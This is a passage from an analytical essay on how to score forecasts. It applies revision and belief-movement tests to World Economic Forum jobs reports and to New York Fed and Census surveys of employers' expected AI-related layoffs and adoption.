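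It also took the slow rise as a sign that technology had been helping people with their tasks instead of taking tasks over. That may be right, but the survey figures can't show it, because they divided all work between humans and machines, with no category for work they do together.

### How revisions should behave

If a forecaster already knows that she will lower her forecast next year, she should lower it now, so a good forecaster's revisions should be unpredictable. The economist William Nordhaus turned this into a test. In *Forecasting Efficiency*, Nordhaus (1987) calls a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available when the forecaster made it. He noted in the working paper that the idea is close to one from finance. If traders already know something that will raise a share's price tomorrow, they will buy the share today and push the price up immediately.

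Outsiders rarely know everything that a forecaster knew, but they do know her past forecasts. Nordhaus therefore proposed a weaker condition, that revisions and final errors should be uncorrelated with earlier revisions. To test it, a scorer collects successive forecasts for the same target year, subtracts each forecast from the next one to get the revisions, and fits a line:

revision = a + b × previous revision + noise

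If the forecasts are efficient, the slope b is zero. A positive slope means that cuts tend to follow cuts and rises tend to follow rises, so the forecaster absorbed the news too slowly. A negative slope means that the forecaster tends to overshoot and then reverse part of the change.

Suppose a forecaster expects machines to do 52% of the work, and then sees evidence that should move her to 36%. She dislikes big changes, so at each edition she closes only half the remaining gap. Her forecasts are 52, 44, 40 and 38, and her revisions are −8, −4 and −2. Each revision is half the size of the one before, so the slope is 0.5. Anyone who noticed the pattern could have made a better forecast by going straight to 36%.

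The constant a in the formula also matters. If a forecaster cuts her figure by exactly 5 points in every edition, her revisions are completely predictable, but a scorer can't calculate a slope because the revisions never vary. The scorer should therefore also check whether the average revision is close to zero.

Nordhaus applied the test to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found a positive correlation between revisions in 50 of 51 tests. An earlier discussion paper, *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, covers about 1,200 adjustments that four major forecasters and the consensus made between 1978 and 1982. These forecasters also took in news slowly, and they seemed averse to large, rapid changes. None of these forecasts were about jobs and automation, but the results are a reason to suspect slow revisions in any institution that dislikes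 contradicting its last report.

The Forum's figures fit this pattern. The implied forecast for 2025 fell by about 5 points in the 2020 edition and about 9 in the 2023 edition. The figure for 2022 also fell, from the 42% employers expected in 2018 to an implied figure of about 39% in the 2020 edition and 34% in the 2023 edition, so the employers' 2020 revision was in the right direction but too small.

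Two revisions prove very little, however. Even if revisions were as random as coin tosses, two in a row would go the same way half the time. The chance falls below 5% only with six in a row. An institution that looks five years ahead and publishes every two or three years will revise its forecast for a given year only once or twice, so the Forum could continue until 2050 without producing six revisions for any single target year.

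One way round this is to combine forecasts of different events, as *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) recommends when there are only a few forecasts of each. A scorer could combine the revisions for several kinds of task, such as data processing, manual work and decision-making, or for several target years. This helps less than the number of revisions suggests, because if the same employers overreact to the same news about AI, their errors will be correlated across every kind of task.

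A positive slope can also arise when everyone is being reasonable. The Forum publishes an average of hundreds of employers' estimates. If each employer sees only her own company and is sensibly cautious about generalizing from it, the average will move only part of the way towards the truth at first, and the rest of the way later, as information spreads. Revisions may also be slow because forecasters are reluctant to differ from one another, which requires a different test that compares several forecasters at the same time.

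### How far should a forecaster move?

A forecaster can pass Nordhaus's test and still change her mind too much. If she keeps moving between 30% and 70% without becoming surer of the answer, she is probably reacting to noise. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin developed a test for this, which compares the movement in a person's beliefs with the reduction in their uncertainty.

For an event that either happens or doesn't, Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure a person's uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the probability she gives the event. This is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. They measure movement by squaring each change in p and adding up the squares. If she updates correctly, her total movement should, on average, equal the fall in her uncertainty.

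For example, the chance of getting two heads in two coin tosses is 25% before the first toss, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50%, and the second toss then takes it to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 1/16 + 1/4, or 5/16. Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

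As with calibration, it takes a lot of data to detect a problem in one person's revisions. For a person who starts at 50%, the expected movement is 0.25, but Augenblick and Rabin find that a single sequence is suspicious at the usual 5% level only when the movement is above 2.69, or about eleven swings between 25% and 75%. Averaging over many questions makes a problem much easier to find. They applied this to forecasts that more than 3,000 people made about nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than there should have been. Prices on the betting market Betfair moved by about the right amount, once they had removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

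Nordhaus's forecasters seem to have revised their forecasts too slowly, while the geopolitical forecasters revised theirs too much. Both findings can be true. Nordhaus studied published economic forecasts, and an institution may be embarrassed to publish a new figure, while the people answering questions about geopolitics could update whenever they liked. The two tests also detect different mistakes. Nordhaus's test checks whether revisions tend to continue or reverse the previous one, and the movement test checks for a tendency to drift back towards 50%. Augenblick and Rabin think a correlation test is probably better at detecting someone who overreacts to news and corrects herself in the next period, and that theirs is better at detecting people who put too little weight on what they already knew.

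Publishing only single figures also prevents scorers from applying the movement test. Augenblick and Rabin prove that when a forecaster gives only an expected value, such as 47%, any sequence of revisions could be reasonable under some set of circumstances. To judge the revisions, a scorer needs the variance as well, which is the square of the standard deviation and measures how uncertain the forecaster was. The expected movement equals the expected fall in the variance.

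For the 2025 task share, the movement is 5² + 9², or 106. If the Forum had given its implied 2018 forecast of 52% a standard deviation of 15 points, the variance would have been 225. A movement of 106 would then be reasonable, and the standard deviation should have fallen to about 11 by 2023. If the standard deviation had been 5 points, the variance would have been 25, and the forecast would have moved more than four times as much as employers should have expected over the whole period. The probability of that happening by chance is at most about 24%. The Forum gave no standard deviation, so nobody can say which case is closer to the truth.

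### Credit for changing early

It is better to score whichever forecast was current on each day and average the scores over the whole period, as forecasting tournaments often do, than to score only the first or last forecast. A correct update then raises the average more the earlier it comes. An institution scored only on its last forecast before the target year could be wrong for six years, correct itself in the final month and still get an excellent score, while one scored only on its first forecast would have no reason to correct itself.

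The Forum's implied forecast for 2025 was 52% for about 25 months, until October 2020, then 47% for about 30 months, and then 38% for about 20 months, until the 2025 edition came out in January of that year. Suppose the true share in 2025 was 37%. The errors are then 15, 10 and 1 points, and their average, weighted by months, is 9.3 points, compared with 1 point for the final forecast alone. The average would have been 5.7 points if employers had already lowered their forecast to 38% in 2020, and 11.5 if they had stayed at 47% until the last month, even though the first and last forecasts would have been the same in all three cases.

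The baseline has to be updated too. Someone who always predicted "no change" would have said 29% at first, 33% from October 2020 and 34% from the end of April 2023, with an average error of 5.1 points. The Forum's skill score over the whole period is therefore about −0.8. Scorers who compare several institutions should also use only the months when all of them had a forecast in force. Otherwise, an institution that published its first forecast in 2024 would beat those that published forecasts in 2018, when the question was harder.

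The true share may not have been 37%. The World Economic Forum's 2025 edition doesn't include the figure that the earlier forecasts predicted. It uses three newer categories instead: 47% of tasks done mainly by humans, 22% mainly by technology and 30% by a combination. To continue the old series, a scorer has to divide that 30% between people and machines. An even split gives a machine share of 37%, but nothing in the survey supports an even split over any other, and the choice of split determines the result of the scoring.

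| How the shared tasks count | Machines' share in 2025 | Average error of the forecasts | Average error of "no change" | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All as human work | 22% | 24 points | 10 points | −1.4 |
| Half and half | 37% | 9 points | 5 points | −0.8 |
| All as machine work | 52% | 6 points | 20 points | +0.7 |

If we count all shared work as machine work, the original forecast of about 52% was right, and employers were wrong to lower it. If we count none of it, even 38% was far too high. The forecasts beat the baseline only if we count roughly 60% or more of the shared work as machine work. There is a good case for having three categories, since much of what people do with AI is shared, and the old question forced employers to assign it to either people or machines. But the series ended just as its best-known forecast came due, and the score for that forecast now depends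 on how we choose to divide the shared work.

### A scoring procedure

The employers in the 2025 edition expect the three categories to be roughly equal by 2030. Nobody knows the outcome yet, so there is still time to decide how to score the forecast. A procedure for this and similar forecasts could be fairly short.

1. Keep a copy of each edition as the institution published it, including the press release, and write down the exact figures and units. In 2020, the text of the Forum's report had people and machines "at parity" by 2025, and the 2023 edition gives the same forecast as 47%. Units cause trouble as well. In 2018 the Forum expected machines' share of hours to rise from 29% to 42%, which is 13 points or 45%, but it also wrote that machines would increase their contribution to specific tasks by 57% on average.

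2. Choose the outcome measure and the naive baseline before the outcome is known. For 2030, the measure could be the same three shares in the first edition that reports them for that year, and the baseline could be that they stay at 47%, 22% and 30%. The score could be the sum of the three absolute errors. Suppose the shares turn out to be 40%, 27% and 33%. The forecast of equal thirds would be off by about 13 points in total and the baseline by 15, for a skill score of about 0.1. If the Forum changes the categories again, the scorer should record the forecast as impossible to score and not go looking for a substitute.

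3. Score every claim, including the dull ones. The 2018 edition had separate forecasts for different kinds of task. Employers expected machines' share of information and data processing to go from 46% to 62% by 2022, and their share of reasoning and decision-making to go from 18% to 27%. A scorer who checks only the overall figure could miss errors that cancel out, and one who picks the most memorable claims afterwards will probably pick the worst or the best. Some claims have no clear outcome, such as the one that 54% of employees would need significant retraining by 2022. The scorer should list these too, so that readers can see how much of an edition nobody can check.

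4. Report revisions separately from accuracy, and only where two forecasts share a target year. For each target year, that means giving the error of the first forecast, the average error over time and the size and direction of each revision. An institution that starts out badly wrong and corrects itself within a year has a poor first forecast and a good record of revision, and a single combined score would hide both.

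## How accurate have the World Economic Forum's reports been?

Nobody can score the World Economic Forum's best-known figures, which estimate how many jobs technology will displace. Its forecasts for particular kinds of work are easier to check. Those from 2016 were about as accurate, judged against US statistics, as a forecast of no change.

The table groups the main claims by the evidence a scorer could check them against. It omits the share of tasks done by machines, which employers overestimated in both 2018 and 2020.

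| Claim | Edition | What a scorer could check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rates for job families, 2015–2020 | 2016 | Official counts of workers by occupation |
| More jobs gained than lost in five of 15 economies | 2016 | The same counts, country by country |
| 75 million jobs displaced and 133 million created by 2022 | 2018 | Nothing |
| Roles that will grow or shrink | 2018, 2020 | Official counts, for roles that have one |
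| Technologies that companies plan to adopt by 2022 | 2018 | A second survey of the same companies |
| Share of core skills that will change | 2016, 2018, 2025 | Nothing so far |
| Net loss of 14 million jobs by 2027, net gain of 78 million by 2030 | 2023, 2025 | Official counts, once the dates arrive |

### Why nobody can score "75 million displaced"

The World Economic Forum wrote in its 2018 report that 75 million jobs "may be displaced" by 2022, and changed "may" to "will" in its press release. Neither version can be checked against an outcome, because no official statistic counts jobs lost to technology.

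Suppose a bank has 1,000 tellers in 2018, installs better cash machines, and has 900 tellers in 2022. The number of tellers the machines displaced depends on how many the bank would have employed in 2022 without them, so it can differ from the drop of 100. If the bank was opening branches and would have employed 1,050 tellers, the machines displaced 150. If it was losing customers and would have needed only 880, they displaced nobody. Economists call the number of tellers the bank would have employed without the machines the counterfactual, and nobody can observe it.

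Total employment doesn't settle the question either, because it shows only the net change. A net gain of 58 million jobs could result from the Forum's 75 million lost and 133 million created, or from 5 million lost and 63 million created.

The 2016 edition has even more detailed claims of this kind, with separate growth rates for each cause of change in each job family, to two decimal places. For office and administrative jobs, it gave −6.20% for the Internet of Things and −6.67% for climate change and scarce natural resources. These rates are hard to check, because an office manager in 2020 could have counted her clerks but couldn't have worked out how many had left because of climate change.

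The Forum could have made its 2018 forecast scorable by naming occupations and countries that statistical agencies already track and giving a range for each. For example, a forecast for an earlier period could have given an 80% probability that US employment of bookkeeping clerks would fall from 1.58 million in May 2015 to between 1.4 and 1.5 million in May 2019. Actual employment was 1.51 million, just above that range.

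That would still not isolate technology's effect. To estimate it, the Forum could have gone back to the same companies in 2022 and compared staffing at those that had adopted a technology with staffing at similar ones that hadn't. The estimate would be imperfect, because if the adopters had taken customers from the others, the technology would look better for jobs than it was.

### The 2016 forecasts for job families

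The World Economic Forum wrote in 2016 that it had calculated job counts only "on an illustrative basis", because it wanted to focus on how job families would do compared with one another. It therefore seems fair to score its growth rates rather than its famous figure of 5 million jobs.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Retail salespersons and cashiers were occupations with highest employment in May 2015* (2016) is a good starting point because the Forum ran its survey in the first half of 2015. The end point can be the US Department of Labor's *May 2019 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates*, the last count before the pandemic.

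In 2015, the Bureau counted 1.93 million stock clerks and order fillers as office workers, but in 2019 it began using a new classification that counts them as transport workers. If a scorer ignores this change, office employment appears to have fallen by 10.6%. Leaving these workers out of the 2015 figure as well gives a fall of 1.9%. The new classification may also have moved smaller numbers of people between other groups.

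The table gives both readings because it's unclear whether the Forum's rates are yearly or five-year totals. For office jobs, a yearly rate of −4.91% would mean a fall of about 18% by May 2019 and 22% by 2020.

| Job family | Forum's rate | By May 2019, if yearly | By May 2019, if a five-year total | US outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | +3.21% | +13.5% | +2.6% | +13.7% |
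| Architecture and engineering | +2.71% | +11.3% | +2.2% | +4.7% |
| Management | +0.97% | +3.9% | +0.8% | +16.1% |
| Business and financial | +0.70% | +2.8% | +0.6% | +16.4% |
| Sales | +0.46% | +1.9% | +0.4% | −0.6% |
| Installation and maintenance | −0.15% | −0.6% | −0.1% | +6.3% |
| Construction and extraction | −0.93% | −3.7% | −0.7% | +13.1% |
| Legal | −1.66% | −6.5% | −1.3% | +8.3% |
| Office and administrative | −4.91% | −18.2% | −3.9% | −1.9% |

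(The legal rate comes from dividing the Forum's forecast of 109,000 lost jobs by the 6.55 million people in legal work.)

The Forum got the direction right for five of the nine families. Someone who predicted growth for every family would have got seven right. The Forum also published forecasts for manufacturing and production (−1.63%), the arts (−1.03%) and education (about +0.5%). Even if it got all three right, it would at most tie at eight out of 12, because predicting growth would also be right for education.

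The Forum did somewhat better on ranking, which is the test closest to its stated aim. The nine families make 36 pairs, and the Forum correctly predicted which family would do better in 23 of them. A random ranking would average 18 correct pairs and would reach 23 or more about 18% of the time, so this is weak evidence of skill. The Forum correctly ranked office work last. Its worst mistake was engineering, which it ranked second but which came seventh.

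The forecasts predicted the size of job changes about as well as a forecast of "no change", whether their rates are read as yearly or as five-year totals. Read as yearly rates, they missed by 10.0 percentage points on average, while "no change" missed by 9.0, for a skill score of about −0.1. Without the correction for stock clerks, that score would be +0.1. Read as five-year totals, they missed by 8.6 points on average, for a skill score of about +0.04. Neither reading makes both of the Forum's most prominent forecasts accurate. As a yearly rate, the forecast for computer jobs is almost exactly right, but the one for office jobs is 16 points too low. As a total, the office forecast misses by only 2 points, but the computer forecast misses by 11.

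At 4.91% a year, the US would have lost 3.6 million office jobs by May 2019, but it lost about 0.4 million. On the yearly reading, seven of the nine forecasts were too pessimistic, and the average signed error was −8 points.

US data can only partially test the forecast, because the Forum's rates are averages for 15 economies with 1.86 billion workers, and the US had only about 138 million employees, or 7% of that total. Office work may have shrunk much faster in Japan or Brazil. But the Forum used US growth projections, among other reference points, to "sense-check and calibrate" the survey answers, so the US should be one of the easier places for it to forecast correctly. A full score would require the ILO's figures for the same occupations in all 15 economies.

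### What the pandemic changes

The forecasts ran to 2020, and scoring them on that year alone would credit the Forum with predicting job losses caused by COVID-19. The next table compares four large US occupations. Its last column comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2021).

| Occupation | May 2015 | May 2019 | May 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail salespersons | 4.61 million | 4.32 million | 3.7 million |
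| Cashiers | 3.48 million | 3.60 million | 3.3 million |
| Customer service representatives | 2.60 million | 2.92 million | 2.8 million |
| General office clerks | 2.94 million | 2.96 million | 2.8 million |

The Forum had expected automated checkouts to reduce demand for traditional sales jobs. In May 2019 the number of cashiers was 3% above its 2015 level. By May 2020 it was 5% below that level, but shops had closed during the pandemic, so the fall is weak evidence for the forecast. Over the same year, the number of general office clerks went from slightly above its 2015 level to about 5% below it. Retail salespersons are better evidence for the forecast, since their numbers had already fallen by 6% before the pandemic.

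The May 2020 figures also understate the shock, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics combines six rounds of surveys from a three-year period, five of which took place before the pandemic.

### Countries, industries and AI in the 2016 edition

The World Economic Forum's *Jobs and the Future of Work* (2016) stated that job gains over five years "will not be enough to offset expected losses". The Forum did forecast more gains than losses in five economies, according to the South African technology site IT-Online: Southeast Asia's ASEAN bloc, Mexico, the UK, the US and Turkey. For the US, it forecast 1.37 jobs gained for each job lost.

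The forecast got the direction right for the US, where total employment grew by 6.5% between May 2015 and May 2019, but its ratio of jobs gained to jobs lost was much too low. Across the nine job families in the table, growing families added 4.1 million jobs and shrinking ones lost 0.5 million, or nearly nine gained for each one lost.

The 2016 edition also contains two forecasts that point in opposite directions. Its headline forecast was a net loss of jobs, but the World Economic Forum also expected employment to grow in eight of nine industries, at rates from 0.61% in basic industries and infrastructure to 2.91% in information and communication technology. Only healthcare had a negative rate, −0.37%. The preface describes a "modestly positive outlook for employment across most industries".

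The two results come from different ways of averaging. The industry figures are simple averages across occupations, so a small, fast-growing occupation counts as much as a large clerical one. The job total gives more weight to job families that employ more people. Unless a scorer chooses one result in advance, the report could be counted as correct whether employment rises, as in the preface, or falls, as in the headline.

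A less dramatic forecast has held up better. Respondents in 2015 expected AI to reduce employment, but not to be advanced enough by 2020 to have a widespread effect. The job families where they expected AI to cut jobs included legal work and business and financial operations, and US employment in these grew by 8% and 16% respectively. Both might have grown faster without AI, so the growth makes a large effect by 2019 less likely but doesn't prove that the effect was small.

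### Lists of growing and declining roles

Each edition also names roles that employers expect to grow or shrink. These lists are popular with careers advisers, but they sometimes change quickly. In 2016 the World Economic Forum wrote that customer service roles "will become obsolete" because companies would monitor service quality through the mobile internet. The number of customer service representatives in the US rose 12% over the next four years. The Forum's 2018 edition listed customer service workers among the roles that would grow by 2022, as an example of work that depends on "distinctively 'human' skills".

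The Forum's pessimism about other clerical jobs looks more justified. In the US, employment of secretaries other than legal, medical and executive ones fell by 11% between May 2015 and May 2019, and employment of bookkeeping clerks fell by 4%. Both were prominent among the expected losses in the 2023 edition, but by then anyone could have predicted further decline by extending the trend. A scorer should give the Forum credit only where it foresaw a change of direction or pace, and a list that gives only directions can't show whether it foresaw a change of pace.

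Many of the roles have no official count. The US Department of Labor has figures for some of the growing roles on the 2018 list, including software developers, training specialists and information security analysts, but no separate figures for innovation managers, process automation experts or blockchain specialists. Its May 2019 figures grouped data scientists with miscellaneous mathematical occupations, a category of 30,810 people. The US had 95 times as many customer service representatives, but each role takes up one line on a list. A scorer who only counted correct lines could rate the Forum highly even if it was wrong about most of the workers.

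The Forum's later surveys don't show whether its earlier forecasts were right. Assuming steady change, employers' 2018 forecasts implied that by 2020 emerging roles would make up 21% or 22% of the workforce and declining roles about 26%. Employers surveyed in 2020 put the shares at 7.8% and 15.4%. It's very unlikely that both groups shrank so much in two years. More probably, different companies answered and sorted their jobs differently. A role may also stop counting as emerging once it has grown, so even a correct forecast might not show up in the next edition.

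### Plans to adopt technology

Companies ought to know their own investment plans better than the future of the global workforce. The World Economic Forum reported in its 2018 edition that 85% of the companies surveyed were likely or very likely to have expanded their use of big data analytics by 2022. Between 23% and 37% planned to invest in robots, depending on the industry. Financial services companies were the most likely to plan to invest in humanoid robots.

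A second survey of the same companies in 2022 could have shown how many had expanded their use of technology, and how many banks had bought humanoid robots, but the Forum's later surveys used different samples. Official surveys wouldn't be a close substitute, because they usually ask whether a company uses a technology, while the Forum asked whether companies would expand their use. A company could truthfully answer yes to the Forum's question if it planned to buy one more software licence.

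Even with a follow-up, 85% would be the wrong number to compare with the outcome. Suppose the 85% of companies that answered "likely" or "very likely" had an average 75% chance of expanding their use of analytics, and the others had a 20% chance. The expected share would be 0.85 × 75% + 0.15 × 20%, or about 67%. If 67% of companies then expanded their use, the companies' answers would have been accurate, but a reader who compared that result with 85% would think that about a fifth of the plans had fallen through. The Forum could avoid this by asking each company for a probability.

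### The share of skills that will change

In 2018 the World Economic Forum predicted that 42% of the core skills required for a job would change by 2022. The equivalent figure in the 2025 edition is 39% by 2030. No agency measures the share of a job's skills that has changed, and the Forum has not measured it afterward either.

In 2016, the World Economic Forum explained how it calculated the original version. Respondents chose the five most important skills for an occupation from a list of 35, once for the present and once for 2020. If three of the five appeared both times, the occupation had 60% "skills stability". On that scale, a change of 42% means about two of the five skills differ.

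An occupation can score as 20% changed because one skill moves from fifth place to sixth. The Forum acknowledged this, but argued that even these shifts imply substantial change. That seems too generous. If an executive thinks negotiation and persuasion are about equally important to a sales job, she may name one for the present and the other for 2020 without expecting the job to change.

The forecast lacks a baseline for how often people give different answers to the same question. The Forum could ask some respondents to name today's top five skills, and ask them again a month later. If the two lists differed by 30%, most of the 42% would be noise, whereas a difference of 5% would make the forecast much more interesting. To score the forecast, the Forum would have to ask about the same occupations in the target year, with the same list of skills. The 2025 edition uses the Forum's own Global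 Skills Taxonomy, while the 2016 list came from a US government database, so comparing the two editions would partly measure the change of list.

### Outside evaluations

Independent scoring of the reports seems to be rare, and critics have mostly examined the method. Soon after the 2018 edition appeared, Oram (2018), in *The future of work goes beyond the predictions*, objected that it relied on existing and mostly large companies. He thought it also overlooked jobs in non-profit organisations, and that the number of new jobs might far exceed even the Forum's optimistic figure. He also doubted that companies would retrain the people who most needed it. These are good reasons to expect errors, but Oram wrote four years before the target date and had no outcomes to check.

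Some researchers have used the Forum's forecasts as if they were outcomes. *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (2025) evaluates language models' predictions about the labour market against two sets of data. The first is an index of job postings from the recruitment site Indeed, which records what employers did. The second is a set of yearly estimates for AI-related occupations, such as machine learning specialists and robotics engineers, from the Forum's 2025 report. Those estimates come from a survey of executives, so a model's predictions can match them and still be wrong about jobs. There is some risk that later writers will cite a match as confirmation of both the model's predictions and the Forum's.

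### The forecasts for 2027 and 2030

The Forum's 2023 edition forecast a net loss of 2% of jobs between 2023 and 2027, while its 2025 edition forecast a net gain of 7% between 2025 and 2030. The first period is nearly over and the second has four years left, but the two forecasts are already hard to reconcile.

Suppose both forecasts apply to the same group of 100 workers in 2023. A steady decline would leave 99 in 2025 and 98 in 2027. A gain of 7% on the 2025 figure would mean about 106 workers in 2030. Employment would therefore have to fall by about 0.5% a year until 2027 and then grow by 2.6% a year. This could happen after a recession, but the Forum's headline figures give no sign that employers expected one. The Forum changed its coverage and questions, so the two forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, but at least one is probably wrong by a wide margin.

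Correctly forecasting a net gain of 7% in jobs by 2030 wouldn't be very impressive. US employment grew by almost that much in the four years to May 2019, with no special help from the trends the Forum describes. A scorer should compare the forecast with a baseline in which employment keeps growing at its past rate, because a baseline of no change would be too easy to beat.

The gross figures need more care, because the totals depend on how finely a scorer divides the workforce. The World Economic Forum estimates that jobs created and displaced by 2030 will together equal 22% of today's formal jobs. A scorer could check this against official counts for 2030 by adding up the changes in separate occupations, as the Forum does. For example, US office work as a whole lost 0.38 million jobs between May 2015 and May 2019, after the correction for stock clerks. Within it, customer service representatives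 gained 0.32 million, so the other office occupations must have lost at least 0.7 million between them. A scorer who treats office work as one group would therefore count 0.38 million jobs lost and none gained, while one who counts customer service representatives separately would count at least 0.7 million lost and 0.32 million gained.

This probably explains part of the jump in forecast job losses from 7.1 million in the 2016 edition, which used 12 broad job families, to 75 million in 2018. The Forum could prevent the same argument over its 2030 forecast by publishing its full list of occupations, with the starting number of jobs and the forecast for each.

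The 2025 figures are also based on answers the World Economic Forum collected from employers between May and September 2024, so they don't account for AI capabilities developed since. If employers have changed their minds, the next edition should show it, provided the Forum asks about 2030 again.

### Warnings that change the outcome

The World Economic Forum could object that scoring its reports as forecasts misses their purpose. In 2016 it described its report as a "call to action" and wrote that people's actions would determine whether the changes led mainly to mass displacement or to new opportunities. In the conclusions to a later edition, it called this a core tenet of the series since it began. If people heed a warning, what it predicted may not happen, and that wouldn't prove the warning was wrong.

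The argument is sound in principle and could apply to some of the Forum's claims. If a government retrains clerks before they lose their jobs, fewer of them will end up unemployed. But successful retraining is a poor explanation for why the 2016 forecast of shrinking office employment failed in the US, where office employment held up much better than the Forum expected. Retraining moves clerks out of clerical work, which would help the forecast come true, as would young people choosing other careers because they had read the report.

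It also doesn't explain the other large errors. It's hard to see how a warning about automation would have led American employers to take on 700,000 more construction workers or 1.1 million more managers.

Publication can also make a forecast more accurate. An executive who reads that 85% of large companies plan to expand their use of big data may decide to do the same. Students who read that demand for data analysts will grow may train as data analysts, which makes analysts easier to hire. If the Forum wants allowances for forecasts that failed because people acted on them, a scorer should also discount forecasts that may have come true for the same reason. Nobody knows how large either effect is.

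The Forum could make its defence testable by publishing two forecasts, one assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are and one assuming that they follow its advice. It would also have to define following the advice, for example as retraining a given number of workers each year. In 2016 it warned that without "urgent and targeted action" governments would face "ever-growing unemployment", but it didn't specify how much action or how much unemployment. No result in 2020 could have counted against the warning, because the Forum could have explained a rise in unemployment by saying leaders had done too little, and a fall by saying they had done enough.

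## Do employers foresee their own decisions about AI and staff?

The World Economic Forum's respondents won't learn until 2030 whether their latest answers were right. Other surveys ask employers what they will do within six months or a year, and some have run long enough to compare the answers with what happened. Employers forecast their total headcount a year ahead fairly well. They have been much worse at forecasting AI's effect on their staff, and around New York far more of them expected layoffs than later reported any.

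### The New York Fed's August surveys

The New York Fed's *Regional Business Surveys* page lists the special questions the bank adds to its monthly surveys four or five times a year. In August 2024, 2025 and 2026, the bank asked firms about their use of AI and its effect on their staff over the past six months. In 2024 and 2025, it also asked what they expected over the next six months.

The table compares service firms' expectations with what service firms reported a year later. The figures come from three articles on the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics: *AI and the Labor Market* (2024), *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025) and *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026).

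| Because of AI, service firms would | Expected, August 2024 | Reported, August 2025 | Expected, August 2025 | Reported, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay off workers | 12% | 1% | 13% | 4% |
| Hire fewer workers | not asked | 12% | nearly a quarter | 15% |
| Hire more workers | 19% | 11% | 10–15% | 13% |
| Retrain workers | 53% | just over a third | nearly half | just over a third |
| *Use AI at all* | 32% | 40% | 44% | 61% |

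(The last row gives shares of all service firms. The other rows give shares of the firms planning to use AI or, for the reported figures, of the firms using it.)

In the first forecast, the share of employers expecting layoffs was 12 times the share that later reported them, and in the second it was about three times. Liberty Street Economics noted the first miss in 2025 and said the miss perhaps tempered the new forecast of 13%, which was also too high.

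A forecast of "no change" would have predicted layoffs and retraining better than employers did. Among service firms using AI, 10% reported layoffs in 2024 and 1% in 2025. Carrying those figures forward a year gives errors of 9 and 3 points, while employers' forecasts were off by 11 and 9, for a combined skill score of about −0.7. Their score on retraining is about −1.8, if "just over a third" means 35% and "nearly half" means 48%. Employers beat "no change" on the use of AI, with a score of +0.3, although they underestimated it both times.

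Manufacturers expected no layoffs in either year and reported none. In both years, nearly half of those planning to use AI expected to retrain workers, but only 14% of users did so in the first year and just over 20% in the second. Manufacturers also underestimated how quickly they would adopt AI. In 2025, 26% were using it and about a third expected to be using it in the future, but a year later 51% were.

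### How much of the miss is real?

The bank never asked firms what they did in the six months their forecasts covered. The August 2024 forecasts ran to February 2025, but the next survey asked about February to August 2025.

This gap may explain all of the first error about AI use. If use among service firms rose steadily from 25% to 40%, it was about 32.5% in the six months in between, almost exactly the 32% of firms that had planned to use AI. The same calculation for the following year gives 50.5%, compared with the 44% that expected to use it, so firms do seem to have underestimated adoption the second time.

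Timing is a weaker explanation for the gap between expected and reported layoffs. The 2025 forecast would have been right only if the share of AI users laying people off had jumped from 1% to 13% and then dropped to 4% within 18 months. The 2024 forecast is harder to dismiss, because one in ten users had just reported layoffs when firms made it, and some of the layoffs they expected may have come that autumn, a period nobody measured.

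The firms planning to use AI are also a different group from those that later used it. In 2024, about three-quarters of current users planned to keep using AI. If that held for service firms, current users accounted for 19 points of the 32 percent that planned to use AI, and the other 13 points were newcomers with no recent experience of how AI would affect their staffing. By the next survey, the users included many firms that had never planned to use it.

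Expressing the forecasts and outcomes as shares of all service firms puts them on the same base. For example, 12% of the 32% of service firms planning to use AI is 3.8% of all service firms.

| Share of all service firms | Expected, August 2024 | Reported, August 2025 | Expected, August 2025 | Reported, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay off workers | 3.8% | 0.4% | 5.7% | 2.4% |
| Hire fewer workers | not asked | 5% | about 11% | 9% |
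| Hire more workers | 6% | 4% | 4–7% | 8% |
| Retrain workers | 17% | about 14% | about 21% | about 21% |

The retraining forecasts and the reduced-hiring forecast now look accurate. More firms used AI than had planned to, but a smaller share of them changed their staffing than forecast, so the two errors roughly cancel. Only the layoff forecasts are still far too high.

One plausible explanation is that firms with big plans for AI know about them in advance, while others start using it without a plan when an employee takes out a subscription. This fits the 2026 survey, in which three-quarters of service firms described their investment in AI as minimal to modest, and only 17% of workers used AI at the median service firm using it. If this explanation is right, many individual firms may have forecast their own actions correctly. To find out, the bank would have to match each firm's forecast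 with that firm's later answer, but its articles compare only the totals.

The question also seems to have changed. Liberty Street Economics described it in 2024 as covering AI that helps produce goods or services, and in 2025 as covering AI in business processes generally. A broader question brings in more firms that use AI only lightly, which raises the share of firms using AI and lowers the share of those firms laying anyone off.

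The surveys cover only New York and northern New Jersey, and different firms may answer each year. They also count firms, not jobs, so a dentist who lays off one receptionist counts as much as a bank that lays off 500 people. Even so, the forecasts were at least double the actual figures on every base, two years in a row, which is decent evidence that these firms expected too many AI layoffs.

### The Census Bureau's national survey

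The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is much larger, going to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. It asks each business whether it has used AI in the last two weeks and whether it expects to be using AI in the next six months. Because the survey runs continuously, a scorer can compare each forecast with the answers given six months later, which avoids the New York Fed's timing problem.

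The early forecasts were too high. In February 2024, 5.4% of businesses were using AI, and *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) reported that businesses expected the share to reach about 6.6% by early autumn. Growth figures for the following year in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) imply that the share was only about 5.7% in September, so a forecast of no change would have been closer.

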